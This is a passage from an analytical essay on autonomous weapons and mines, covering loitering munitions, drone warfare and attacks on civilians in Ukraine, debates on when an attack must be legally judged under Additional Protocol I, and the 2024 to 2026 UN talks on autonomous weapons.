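Like a mine that recognises only tanks, a weapon that recognises only radars does not detect people nearby. Airports, ships and weather stations also use radar, so it matters a great deal which signals the weapon is set to accept. One speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting argued that existing automated weapons remain predictable because people restrict their tasks and the settings where they are used. The Harpy's reputation as a relatively controllable autonomous weapon depends on both restrictions.

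IAI says its smaller model, the Mini Harpy, can also attack targets that are not emitting radar signals. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a camera and infrared seeker alongside the radar seeker, and automatic engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". Crews can no longer protect a radar by switching it off, but the weapon must then recognise objects by sight or heat, which is harder than matching a signal. It has a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps an operator involved. According to Janes, IAI says that operators can stop an attack at any stage. An outsider who sees the weapon strike cannot tell which mode its users had chosen, a difficulty that Spider's proposed override also raised.

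### The drone-covered front in Ukraine

Drones also deny ground along the front in Ukraine, although pilots still fly most of them. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Greg Myre, October 2026) describes a belt 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) deep on each side of a front more than 700 miles long. By these figures, the total area is 36,000 to 73,000 square kilometres, larger than Belgium even at the lower end.

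Drones with thermal cameras find people by day and night. A spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade told NPR that one group took four hours to walk a kilometre because it hid whenever it heard a drone. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American research organisation, said that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile, mostly underground. Their main job is to report Russians to drone crews further back, who then attack.

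Russian troops also move in small numbers. *Smrtonosna zona duga oko 20 km gdje se vode najžešće bitke*, the Croatian newspaper Večernji list's account of a November 2025 POLITICO report, describes assault groups of two to eight soldiers that take two or three days to assemble. A military doctor said the wounded often have to walk or crawl up to five kilometres to reach an armoured vehicle. At the pace of the group in NPR's report, five kilometres would take 20 hours.

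Estimates of the belt's depth vary widely. Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi*, which relays a Business Insider report, quotes one Ukrainian official who put it at up to 50 km in some sectors and another who said 20 to 40 km. President Zelenskyy had said 10 to 20 km in August 2025. Dnes.bg's *Фронтовата линия се променя*, summarising a Telegraph report in Bulgarian, says that Ukrainian drones can now strike 150 km (93 miles) behind the front, but this figure measures how far some drones can reach rather than how far back any movement is likely to draw an attack. In late November 2026 a military analyst quoted by DonPress' *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026) said only that Ukraine's zone extended tens of kilometres into Russian positions. Ukrainian officials want allies to pay for drones, which gives them a reason to favour the larger numbers.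 The middle of the range has some support from the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the fighting, which found that neither army could gather enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front for a major breakthrough.

Some people do get through the zone. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone pilot, said that some soldiers hold positions there for long periods and that others can sometimes relieve them. Fog and rain help attackers, and Russian troops used such weather to break through near Pokrovsk in early November 2025, after a year of failed attempts. Mines work as well in fog as in clear weather, which is one reason both armies still lay them in areas where drones operate.

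The share of casualties that drones cause is uncertain. According to a photo caption in Myre's report, the vast majority of casualties occur in the kill zone, but the zone also contains mines and is within artillery range, so these casualties cannot all be attributed to drones. Neither army has let outsiders check its casualty records, and officials who run or fund drone units benefit from crediting drones with more casualties.

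The evidence about civilians is better. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, cites updates from the UN human rights office showing that short-range drones had become the leading cause of civilian casualties near the front. In August 2024, the governor of Kherson region said that drones had caused almost half of the region's casualties over 30 days. He is a Ukrainian official describing one of the worst-hit regions, so his figure should not be applied to the whole front, still less to soldiers.

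### Drones that wait beside roads

Hovering drains a drone's battery, so a pilot may land the drone beside a road and watch through its camera. When a vehicle appears, the pilot flies the drone into it. Colonel Pavlo Palisa, the deputy head of Zelenskyy's office and a former front-line commander, told POLITICO that drones now lie in ambush and cut off supplies. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, which jammers cannot interrupt.

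The pilot decides when the waiting drone strikes, so it resembles a command-detonated mine that can move. If soldiers added a sensor that fired the charge whenever something came near, the drone would become victim-activated, and a driver on the road could not tell which kind it was.

Palisa is well placed to know what drones do, but he speaks for one side. The Commission's evidence from Kherson independently confirms part of his account. Russian drones hovered over neighbourhoods for long periods, and some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive. This establishes that pilots wait for targets, though with drones in the air rather than on the ground. A drone that runs out of power beside a road also leaves behind an explosive charge that nobody controls, like the armed sea drones drifting in the Black Sea.

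### Drones that drop mines

A drone pilot who drops a mine chooses the spot, but as with any victim-activated mine, nobody decides when it fires. Drones could place mines more accurately than rockets, and their video could provide the record that the 1996 protocol requires.

The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine heard about such mines while investigating attacks by piloted drones. In its report *They are hunting us* (2025), residents and local officials along the Dnipro river say that drones dropped mines in several places and on the roads between them. One official said she stepped on a mine in November 2024 while helping to evacuate two men whom a drone had injured, and lost the lower part of her leg. Another official said that a 71-year-old man had lost part of a leg in the same way.

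The Commission's October 2025 report also lists butterfly mines, small anti-personnel mines with a wing-like shape, among the explosives that Russian forces attached to drones. The Commission based that list on testimony and on videos and photographs from several sources. The evidence for the two injuries is weaker, because the Commission relays local officials' accounts of them and does not include them among its detailed cases. Its findings support the claim that drones carried mines, but they are not enough to estimate how many the drones laid.

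### Drones that finish an attack after the link fails

The radio link between pilot and drone often fails near the end of an attack. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the target may carry a jammer. In automated final guidance, the pilot marks a target on screen while the link still works. Software then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot loses the video.

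The pilot has chosen the target but cannot call off the attack after the link fails. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from the target takes 18 seconds to arrive. In that time, a person can walk 25 metres and a bus at 50 km/h can travel 250 metres. Software that searches for a new target after losing the first would remove much more human control. The drone would then resemble a Harpy with a less reliable target profile, because no person would have chosen what it hit.

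In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, a June Reuters article, Hunder (2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones but that Ukraine was already using AI to fly drones at targets. This is better evidence of the general practice than a manufacturer's advertisement, but it does not establish how often the software completes an attack alone or hits the wrong thing. Online footage cannot settle the question, because the video from a drone that explodes on impact usually ends just before it hits. A broken link also ends the video, so the viewer cannot tell who or what steered the last few metres.

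| Question | Harpy NG | Piloted drone beside a road | Mine dropped by a drone | Drone with automated final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The users who set its search area | The pilot and his commander | The pilot and his commander | The pilot and his commander |
| Who chose the target profile? | Its designers and users: radar signals | No profile; the pilot chooses the target | The mine's designers | The pilot marks one object; the software follows it |
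| How long does it stay live? | Up to nine hours in the air | While its battery lasts; the charge may stay dangerous | Until something sets it off, its fuze fails or someone clears it | Usually seconds after the link fails |
| Can anyone recall it? | Not in fully autonomous use, so far as published accounts show | Yes, while the link works | Only by clearing it | Not after the link fails |
| What does a human know when it fires? | That a matching radar was probably transmitting | What the live video shows | Nothing about the victim | What the video showed before the link failed |

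### The attacks on civilians in Kherson

Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro. From July 2024, Russian drone crews on the far bank systematically attacked civilians in the city and nearby villages, according to *They are hunting us*. Most of their drones were commercial models they had modified to drop explosives.

The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos of attacks. It matched 124 of the videos to exact places, traced some of the victims they showed, and collected death certificates and medical reports. For its October report, it interviewed another 226 people, some about deportations rather than drones, and located 247 more videos.

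The most telling evidence was footage from the drones' own cameras, posted on Telegram channels with links to the Russian units. One of these channels had more than 50,000 followers. The videos show pilots following cyclists, cars, buses and ambulances. A 23-year-old woman told investigators that a drone had followed her bicycle in September 2024 and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. The video had been posted on a Telegram channel with a boast about the attack's precision. Because her account and the footage came from opposite sides of the war, it is unlikely that either side invented the attack.

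The channels also published a map that marked about 45 square kilometres as a "red zone" and warned that any vehicle there was a legitimate target. By 2025 crews were coordinating attacks on houses. One drone would break a hole in the roof, a second would drop an explosive through it to start a fire, and others would circle overhead to keep neighbours from putting it out.

In May 2025 the Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and that posting the videos was also a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. It also found murder as a crime against humanity, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy. It found that a primary purpose of the campaign was to spread terror. It said that driving people from their homes might amount to another crime against humanity, forcible transfer. In October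 it concluded that this crime had been committed, with evidence from more than 300 km of the river and its estuary, up from 100 km in May.

Local Ukrainian authorities counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured in this wider area between July 2024 and the October report. The Commission's finding of intent depends much less on these totals than on what the pilots could see. But the Commission is not a court, and it has not tested its evidence in a trial where the accused pilots or commanders could respond.

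Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not answer 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. Russia accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas. The Commission tried to investigate, but it could not enter those areas, and the former residents it reached had not seen such attacks themselves. It therefore reached no conclusion about whether the accusation is true.

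Russia's most direct public reply concerned a later inquiry. On 26 October 2026, a United Nations in Ukraine press release, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026), announced the Commission's findings on attacks against the energy system. Russia's UN mission dismissed the findings as resting on "falsified data", according to Hindustan Times' *UN probe says Russia committed war crimes by targeting Ukraine energy sites*. Russia has maintained throughout the war that it attacks only military targets and related infrastructure, but neither this claim nor the mission's dismissal explains the footage from Kherson.

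### What a pilot's decision secures

The Kherson pilots had almost everything that advocates of human control ask for, and they used that control to kill civilians. They had a clear view, a working link and often plenty of time, which Spider's operators could not count on. They chose individual targets and took a positive action to start each attack.

A pilot who can recognise a civilian on camera can spare her or chase her, so human control over an attack does not ensure that the attack is lawful. The "red zone" posts amount to a target profile of anything that moves, which people then applied to individual victims. That profile is cruder than the cable trigger on a 1980s anti-tank mine.

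The pilots' role made responsibility easier to establish. Their cameras showed what they knew when they attacked, and the Commission identified several drone units, operators and commanders. If the army had sent out drones that attacked human shapes automatically, a prosecutor would have had to prove what a commander knew at launch about the weapon and the people in the area. The commander could have blamed a software fault. He would still have been responsible for choosing an indiscriminate weapon, but it would have been much harder to prove that he intended to kill a particular cyclist.

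Piloted attacks also need many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. If some did refuse in Kherson, they did not stop the campaign. With autonomous drones, a few officers could order such attacks without needing many willing pilots.

A drone that attacked only tanks would not have struck a woman on a bicycle. But an army that intends to drive civilians out has no reason to install such a restriction, or could switch it off. A narrow target profile helps prevent mistakes, but helps prevent crimes only if someone outside the unit can enforce it.

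### Should software finish the attack when jamming breaks the link?

A pilot may identify a tank on an empty road and mark it before a jammer cuts his link. By then he has already decided to attack. Without final guidance, the drone may miss the tank and come down with a live charge somewhere else, perhaps on a house. Software that keeps it on course could make the attack more accurate, which would benefit both the army and any civilians nearby. Failed attacks also lead to more flights, and each extra flight exposes a crew to more danger because Russian forces hunt Ukrainian drone crews. This added risk is serious for an army with fewer than ten soldiers on some miles of front.

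Jensen, an American law professor, offers a broader legal defence. He argues that the rules on precautions require an attacker to carry out certain analyses but do not require a human to do them, and that machines may one day do them as well as humans or better. Only a small part of this argument is needed to defend final guidance, because a human has already chosen the target. But the usual tracking software keeps an object in the middle of the picture and does not perform the analyses Jensen describes. It may be unable to detect that a bus has pulled up alongside the object.

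Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI would speed up decisions and favour the side with better data. He has a stake in the technology, and he was mainly describing networks that make recommendations to human commanders. Speed matters less here, because the pilot has already decided and the problem is that his commands no longer reach the drone.

The objection is that the pilot loses control just when he could see the target most clearly. A figure that looks like a soldier from 500 metres may turn out at 50 metres to be a farmer with a spade or a man with his hands up. A pilot with a working link can still turn the drone away and so meet the duty in Article 57 to cancel the attack. The ICRC, quoted by Jensen, maintains that AI systems used in attacks must allow combatants to make such context-specific judgements. The tracker may also lose the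 marked object behind smoke or trees and lock on to a similar one.

*Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* also raises a concern about precedent, because the way states buy and use these weapons already shows a trend towards more autonomy in targeting. Software that can follow a marked tank needs only one more step to look for an unmarked one. When pilots expect to lose their links to their drones, a commander may want drones that can look for unmarked targets, particularly if he has too few pilots.

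A pilot can watch and steer a drone through an optical fibre until the end of its flight, even when radio is jammed. This weakens the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it cannot replace radio on every flight.

There is a good case for letting software steer a drone on its final approach when a pilot has marked a recognisable military vehicle, only seconds of flight remain, and the software cannot switch to another target. The case is much weaker when the targets are people on foot, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians in those seconds. To keep to these limits, an army would have to program the drone to abandon the attack if it lost the marked object, and decide beforehand where the drone should then come down.

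## When an attack must be judged: at activation or at firing

A drone pilot who marks a tank on his screen decides to attack it seconds before the drone arrives. An engineer might arm a mine on a footpath three days before a farmer steps on it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which for the mine means the commander and perhaps the engineer. They have no particular person to verify when the mine is armed, and neither of them is there when the farmer steps on it.

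If the law requires only a sound judgement when a mine is activated, the explosion may be lawful even if it maims a farmer days later. But if the law requires a judgement about the person the mine is about to hit, someone or something has to make that judgement just before the mine fires, and a pressure plate is not capable of making it.

### When a laid mine becomes an attack

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, which fits mines badly. If an engineer lays a mine on Monday and a farmer steps on it on Thursday, the engineer's work is not violent in itself, and the farmer is the only person who acts on Thursday. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol treats a laid mine as an attack whenever it directly endangers a person. An attack can therefore begin before the explosion, but the commentary does not specify exactly when. The danger might become direct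 when the engineer arms the mine, when the farmer turns onto the mined path, or when he steps on the mine.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, cites rival answers. One is Diego Mauri's view that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target, which would date the attack on the footpath to Thursday. Another comes from a 2021 SIPRI study, which compares activating an autonomous weapon to placing a mine, if what counts is the act that sets events in motion. That would date the attack to Monday.

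If the attack is dated to Thursday, when the weapon fires, the commander still has duties on Monday, because Article 57 also binds people who plan a future attack. But the verification must still be accurate on Thursday, when nobody is there to update it. Jonathan Kwik, another scholar Sari cites, observes that treating each firing as the attack would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

The 1996 protocol on mines gives some support to judging an attack at activation. It defines indiscriminate use as a kind of "placement", so an army can break the rule before anything explodes. The support is limited, because the drafters evidently did not think a careful decision at the start was enough. They also imposed duties that continue after laying, such as guarding certain minefields and clearing them when the fighting ends.

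The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, acknowledges that lawyers disagree, but holds that each time a weapon selects and engages a particular target is a separate attack, which begins at activation. Arming a field of 960 mines would therefore begin as many as 960 attacks. This rules out stretching the word "attack" in the way Article 36 feared. On this view, a commander may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together only if they are related, as when loitering munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system.

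An attack that begins when someone activates a mine may continue until the mine fires or becomes inactive. If it does, the duty to cancel an attack on a civilian lasts just as long. Saying that the attack begins at activation therefore doesn't settle whether a judgement made then is enough.

### The argument that activation is enough

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then military lawyers at the US Naval War College, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Their paper *Out of the Loop* (2013) starts from the premise that no such system is ever entirely free of humans, because a designer or operator has to program its parameters and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular battlespace. They conclude that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but that others would be unlawful only if someone used them in breach of the ordinary rules.

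If these are the human decisions behind an attack, judging the attack by them is natural. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decide, and a commander whose shell kills a passer-by they could not have foreseen has not necessarily broken the law. On this reasoning, a mine only lengthens the time between the decision and the harm.

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not state the organisation's own position, goes further, arguing that autonomous control is itself human control because people write the software that defines the weapon's decision process. On this view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon replaces a "live" decision with one that people made earlier, rather than handing the decision to a machine. The earlier decision may be more like a general policy than a choice of target.

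The post is right that a machine is not a rival decision-maker to whom a commander can pass the blame. But people can write a weapon's instructions without judging the situation in which it applies them. The people who designed the spring in the footpath mine knew nothing about the farmer. One reader of the post asked whether a programmer's choice of software corresponds to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. The post partly allows for this, accepting that an attacker must still meet every legal duty and that some situations may require a great deal of direct human involvement.

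The argument also depends on the weapon behaving as its makers intended. In reply to another reader, the post's author says that developers would have to limit what a learning system could learn, and test the results. He leaves open whether lawyers would have to review the weapon again each time its behaviour changed significantly.

Judgement at activation works best when little can change before the weapon fires. A gunner who fires a sensor-fuzed shell at a column of tanks relies on a judgement perhaps a minute old. The navy that laid a CAPTOR mine relied on one that was months old, but few civilians travel underwater. Schmitt and Thurnher did not have such weapons in mind when they wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. CAPTOR, which fits the definition they quote, had already left service by then. Their premise is therefore little help in deciding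 how old a judgement may become.

### The ICRC's conditions

The ICRC also places the legal judgement at activation, but for a different reason. It holds that only people can decide whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon by definition selects its target without human intervention, people have to decide beforehand.

This makes the judgement much more demanding than Schmitt and Thurnher's premise suggests. The user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. She must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. For the footpath mine, she must be satisfied on Monday that everyone who might step on it before it goes dead will be a lawful target, and no commander could be satisfied of that for an unguarded path beside a field.

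The ICRC concludes that users can judge an attack at activation only if there are strict limits on time, area, number of strikes and type of target. It would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because their legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and firing. A lorry, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon. A soldier's status can change within seconds, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban the use of such weapons against people.

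It also says that the user's duties continue after activation. Attackers must, where feasible, keep collecting information during the attack, and it says that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. A self-deactivation mechanism or a better fuze doesn't automatically meet the duty either. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or allow time for a warning, the law may require the commander to use that weapon instead.

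### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that nobody can complete verification at activation when the weapon will choose its own target. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the particular person or object that the attack will strike. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

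He finds the same idea in court judgments and military manuals. In the *Strugar* case, which concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not simply assert that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the *Dragomir Milošević* case, the appeal judges did not accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not complete verification, because the attacker must keep reassessing the target until the attack.

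These authorities are good evidence that a commander cannot justify an explosion solely on the ground that the mine lay in a military area. They are weaker evidence about when an attack must be judged, because the two court cases concerned weapons that people aimed and fired. The judges did not have to decide what verification means when the target is still unknown at the time a person last acts.

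Sari divides the duty into four parts:

- Gathering information means finding out what the possible target is and what is happening around it.
- Assessing reliability means testing whether that information is accurate and recent enough to act on.
- Legal characterisation means deciding whether the target is a military objective that the attacker may lawfully attack.
- Individuation means confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one to which the other three parts relate.

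In NATO's targeting procedure, the decision that a target is lawful may come days or weeks before the strike. Analysts assemble a file on a proposed target, others check the intelligence, and a headquarters decides whether the target is lawful. Just before the strike, the crew must make a "positive identification", matching the real building or vehicle in front of them to the file. According to Sari, verification is complete only then.

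Before activating an autonomous weapon that searches for its own target, the operator can decide which class of object is lawful to attack but has no individual object to confirm. The weapon has to pick out the individual target itself after activation.

Attackers must do everything feasible to identify a target correctly, but they do not have to guarantee success. Delegates in the 1970s rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a target correctly. States differ on how certain an attacker must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

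### Two model weapons

Sari tests the argument on two models based on real Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The Harpy waits for a radar signal. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and software trained on images. In its standard use, a pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for two kinds of vehicle, air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch.

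| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 as Sari imagines it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of enemy radar signals; the weapon listens for transmissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon's camera searches the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon tests each signal | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each image |
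| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch that both kinds of vehicle are lawful targets |
| Individuation | The weapon matches a radar and dives on it at once | The weapon ranks the vehicles it finds, picks one and tracks it until impact |

The Harpy plays a modest part in determining whether a target is lawful, because the signal it detects is also what makes the radar a lawful target. The imagined bomb relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, since a vehicle can have the outline of a self-propelled gun without being one. The bomb also has to keep tracking the vehicle it has chosen until it strikes. If it could adjust its own target profiles, it would begin to change the legal characterisation that people had made before launch.

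Neither model accounts for bystanders. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage before knowing which target the weapon will attack and what is near it, so the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected a target. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which he says current AI is not sophisticated enough to do. Or it can call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful militarily.

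### May a machine do part of the judging?

Sari thinks the ICRC cannot hold both of its positions. If part of the legal judgement has to wait until a target exists, and only people may make legal judgements, then no weapon that chooses its own target could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would drop the claim that only people may make the judgement. Article 57 specifies who bears the duty, and he finds nothing in it that prevents those people from using a machine to carry it out. He argues that a machine could even apply the rule on doubtful civilian status, by holding fire whenever its confidence is too low.

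The ICRC has a better reply to Sari's objection than Sari allows. Judgement at activation can be complete enough when the user knows everything that could trigger the weapon and nothing new can arrive. Suppose a commander has watched a closed valley for a day and knows that the only vehicles in it are 12 enemy tanks, with no civilians nearby. She releases an anti-tank weapon that will search the valley for ten minutes. She does not know which tank it will hit, but she has checked all 12, so whether the target is lawful does not depend on which one it hits. If a road runs into the valley, a vehicle she has never seen may arrive, and Sari's objection applies in full.

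The two positions are also closer on timing than they first appear, because both require attackers to keep their information current after the initial decision, where feasible. They disagree mainly about whether software may make the remaining judgments. Sari argues that if a person can verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. He would allow the machine to do all four parts only if it were reliable enough and the military disadvantage of involving a person far outweighed the added protection for civilians.

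Those conditions are hard to meet. An army would have to prove that the machine is reliable in the place where it plans to use it. "Military cost" is also a loose standard, because a commander short of soldiers can nearly always say that supervision would take too many of them.

### Applying the argument to mines

Sari excludes mines because he does not consider them autonomous weapons. He regards a mine as a passive device that reacts to its victim without comparing possible targets. The ICRC disagrees and calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine with a pressure plate is clearly passive, but the PTKM-1R is much harder to classify because it compares a vehicle's sound with a database and launches a munition that searches for the vehicle.

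Article 57 applies to attacks with any weapon, so the duty to verify does not depend on this classification. Sari argues that verification concerns the particular person a weapon will hit. If so, there is no obvious reason why verification should concern only a general class of people when the weapon is a mine.

Applied to the footpath mine, his four parts expose a serious failure. The commander gathered information on Monday and judged it reliable, and the legal characterisation was sound because enemy soldiers are lawful targets. But the army left individuation to a spring that a farmer could trigger as easily as a soldier.

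None of Sari's three ways of dealing with bystanders works for most mines either. A simple mine cannot send data to a person or assess proportionality, and it has no sensor that would make it hold fire. An anti-tank mine with a good classifier may single out its target well but still not detect a bus next to it. Sari's argument would permit very little use of mines where civilians may come, though it sounds permissive because it allows machines to make legal assessments.

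An army could address this by controlling access to the area. If soldiers fence and guard a minefield, the situation is close to that of the closed valley, because they know who can get in. The judgement made at activation then remains sound for as long as the guards stay.

### How a judgement ages

Suppose a commander checks an area carefully and finds no civilians. Each day after that, there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians will start using it, perhaps because the fighting has moved away or the harvest is due. The chance that they have started within *d* days is 1 − 0.98^*d*. That chance is 0.3 per cent after four hours, 4 per cent after 48 hours and 26 per cent after 15 days, the three common timer settings on American scatterable mines. For a mine without a timer, the chance passes 50 per cent on the thirty-fifth day.

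The figure of 2 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Daily chance that civilians start using the area | After 4 hours | After 48 hours | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (remote desert) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% (the example above) | 0.3% | 4% | 26% |
| 20% (farmland near a village) | 4% | 36% | 96% |

A four-hour minefield near the village is about as risky by this measure as a 48-hour one in the main example, so a time limit that makes sense in one place may be far too long in another. The table shows only the chance that civilians have arrived, not the chance that a mine hurts one of them. The law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes unlawful.

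Supporters of judgement at activation cannot ignore these figures, because a competent commander can estimate them on the first day. In the main example, a commander who chooses 15 days accepts a one-in-four chance that civilians will be using the minefield before it expires. Because that change is foreseeable, the ICRC's standard would require her to be satisfied that strikes would still be lawful if it happened. On Sari's view, the estimate cannot replace verification of the target, because a strike on the twelfth day must be judged by who is there that day.

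Timers limit how old a judgement can become only if someone makes a new judgement when they expire. An army could keep an area mined for 15 days by laying 90 four-hour minefields in succession. If nobody checked the area again during that time, the chance that civilians had arrived by the end would still be 26 per cent. Similarly, if an operator has to renew a networked mine's permission to fire every six hours, each renewal adds no judgement unless the operator has learned something new.

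Checking the area again after the mines are activated helps only if the army can switch them off. Suppose soldiers check the area in the main example every 48 hours and switch the mines off at once if civilians have arrived. Civilians are just as likely to come at some point during the 15 days, but the average time they share the area with live mines falls from about two days to about six hours. Being able to switch the mines off would not help without the checks, because the soldiers would not know that civilians had arrived.

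Real changes also tend to come suddenly. A ceasefire or a retreat can bring a whole village home in one morning, so a steady daily chance understates the danger afterwards. On the footpath, the important change came on Wednesday, when the fighting moved away. A commander who reviewed her minefields every Friday would have been a day late, but one who reviewed them after every major change in the front would have caught it.

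### Who answers for a wrong firing

SIPRI's 2021 report distinguishes state responsibility from individual responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it, breaches one of its obligations and has no recognised excuse. If the conduct is continuing, the state must stop it, and in any case it must make full reparation. The engineer belongs to the armed forces, so her conduct is easy to attribute to the state.

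Whether there was a breach is much harder to settle, because it depends on when the attack must be judged. If Monday's judgement was reasonable and was all the law required, there may be no breach, and the farmer may have no legal claim for an unlawful attack. If the duty continued, his lawyers could ask what the army did on Wednesday, when it might have been feasible to send someone back to lift the mine, or at least to warn the village.

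Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, only natural persons can be guilty, which excludes the weapon itself. A prosecutor must prove a serious violation of humanitarian law, a recognised form of participation in it and a guilty state of mind, which under the Statute generally means intent and knowledge. The engineer did not know that the farmer would come and did not intend to hurt him. A conviction seems unlikely unless the commander knew that villagers used the path.

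An honest mistake with an ordinary shell can also kill a civilian without anyone committing a crime. A long delay makes the problem worse because it spreads the relevant knowledge among more people. The designer knows what the sensor confuses, the engineer knows where the mine is, and a patrol that passes on Wednesday may know that the farmers have come back. Each can truthfully say they lacked some fact that would have shown the danger. By Thursday the area may have a new commander who did not lay the mines and may not know about them.

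That officer's position would change if she could switch the minefield off. If she also had a record of it and reports that civilians were returning, leaving it live would be her own decision, and she could no longer say that everything was settled before she arrived. An army that gives someone the power to stop a weapon therefore also makes it easier to identify who should have stopped it.

### Would written advance directives help?

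Before activation, a commander could write down the terms on which a weapon may fire without further approval from her. In such an advance directive for the footpath mine, she might write that intelligence indicates an enemy patrol will use the path before Wednesday, that no civilian has used it for two weeks, and that the mine may stay live until noon on Wednesday. She might add that this authority ends at once if the fighting moves away or anyone sees a villager, and name the lieutenant who must check and lift the mine.

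The directive would help most in assigning responsibility, because it would record what the commander knew and assumed, which an investigator otherwise has to reconstruct. In Kherson, the pilots' video supplied that evidence, but a mine leaves no such record. A commander who had to write down how many civilians she expected might also choose a shorter timer. An officer who took over the area would learn which minefields she had inherited and when the permission for each ended.

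A directive would do much less for verification, because it can describe a class of lawful targets but can't confirm that the person on the path belongs to it. The ICRC's view that advance instructions are not sufficient by themselves applies directly. The directive also goes out of date along with the judgement it records. A condition such as "until the fighting moves away" has no effect on a mine that cannot detect whether the fighting has moved, so someone has to notice that it has and be able to reach the weapon.

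Commanders could also use directives to avoid blame. A commander might sign a standard form for every minefield and later produce it as proof of care, or write the conditions so broadly that the permission to fire never ends. Investigators would have to ask whether she had good grounds for what she wrote, and whether the lieutenant she named had the time, the map and the equipment to lift the mine by noon on Wednesday.

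## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can judge an attack days in advance, but limits on time, area and targets would make such a judgement safer whichever side is right. From 2024 to 2026 governments discussed limits of this kind in Geneva under the CCW, which also regulates mines. They agreed on a set of "elements" in September 2026. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn these into an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

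### How the expert group works

Governments held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2023 the convention's members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol, like the one on mines, or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same text.

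The group decides by consensus, so it adopts nothing if any member objects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. The convention has 128 members, so those 66 would win narrowly if the group held votes.

The rule also gives each state leverage over procedure. At the opening of the last session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure but said it would regard its acceptance as void if non-governmental organisations politicised the work or accused member states of anything, according to a transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

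In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. The argument for requiring consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Canada and its partners left the consensus process in 1996 and went on to secure a ban on anti-personnel mines, but neither Russia nor the United States has ever joined it.

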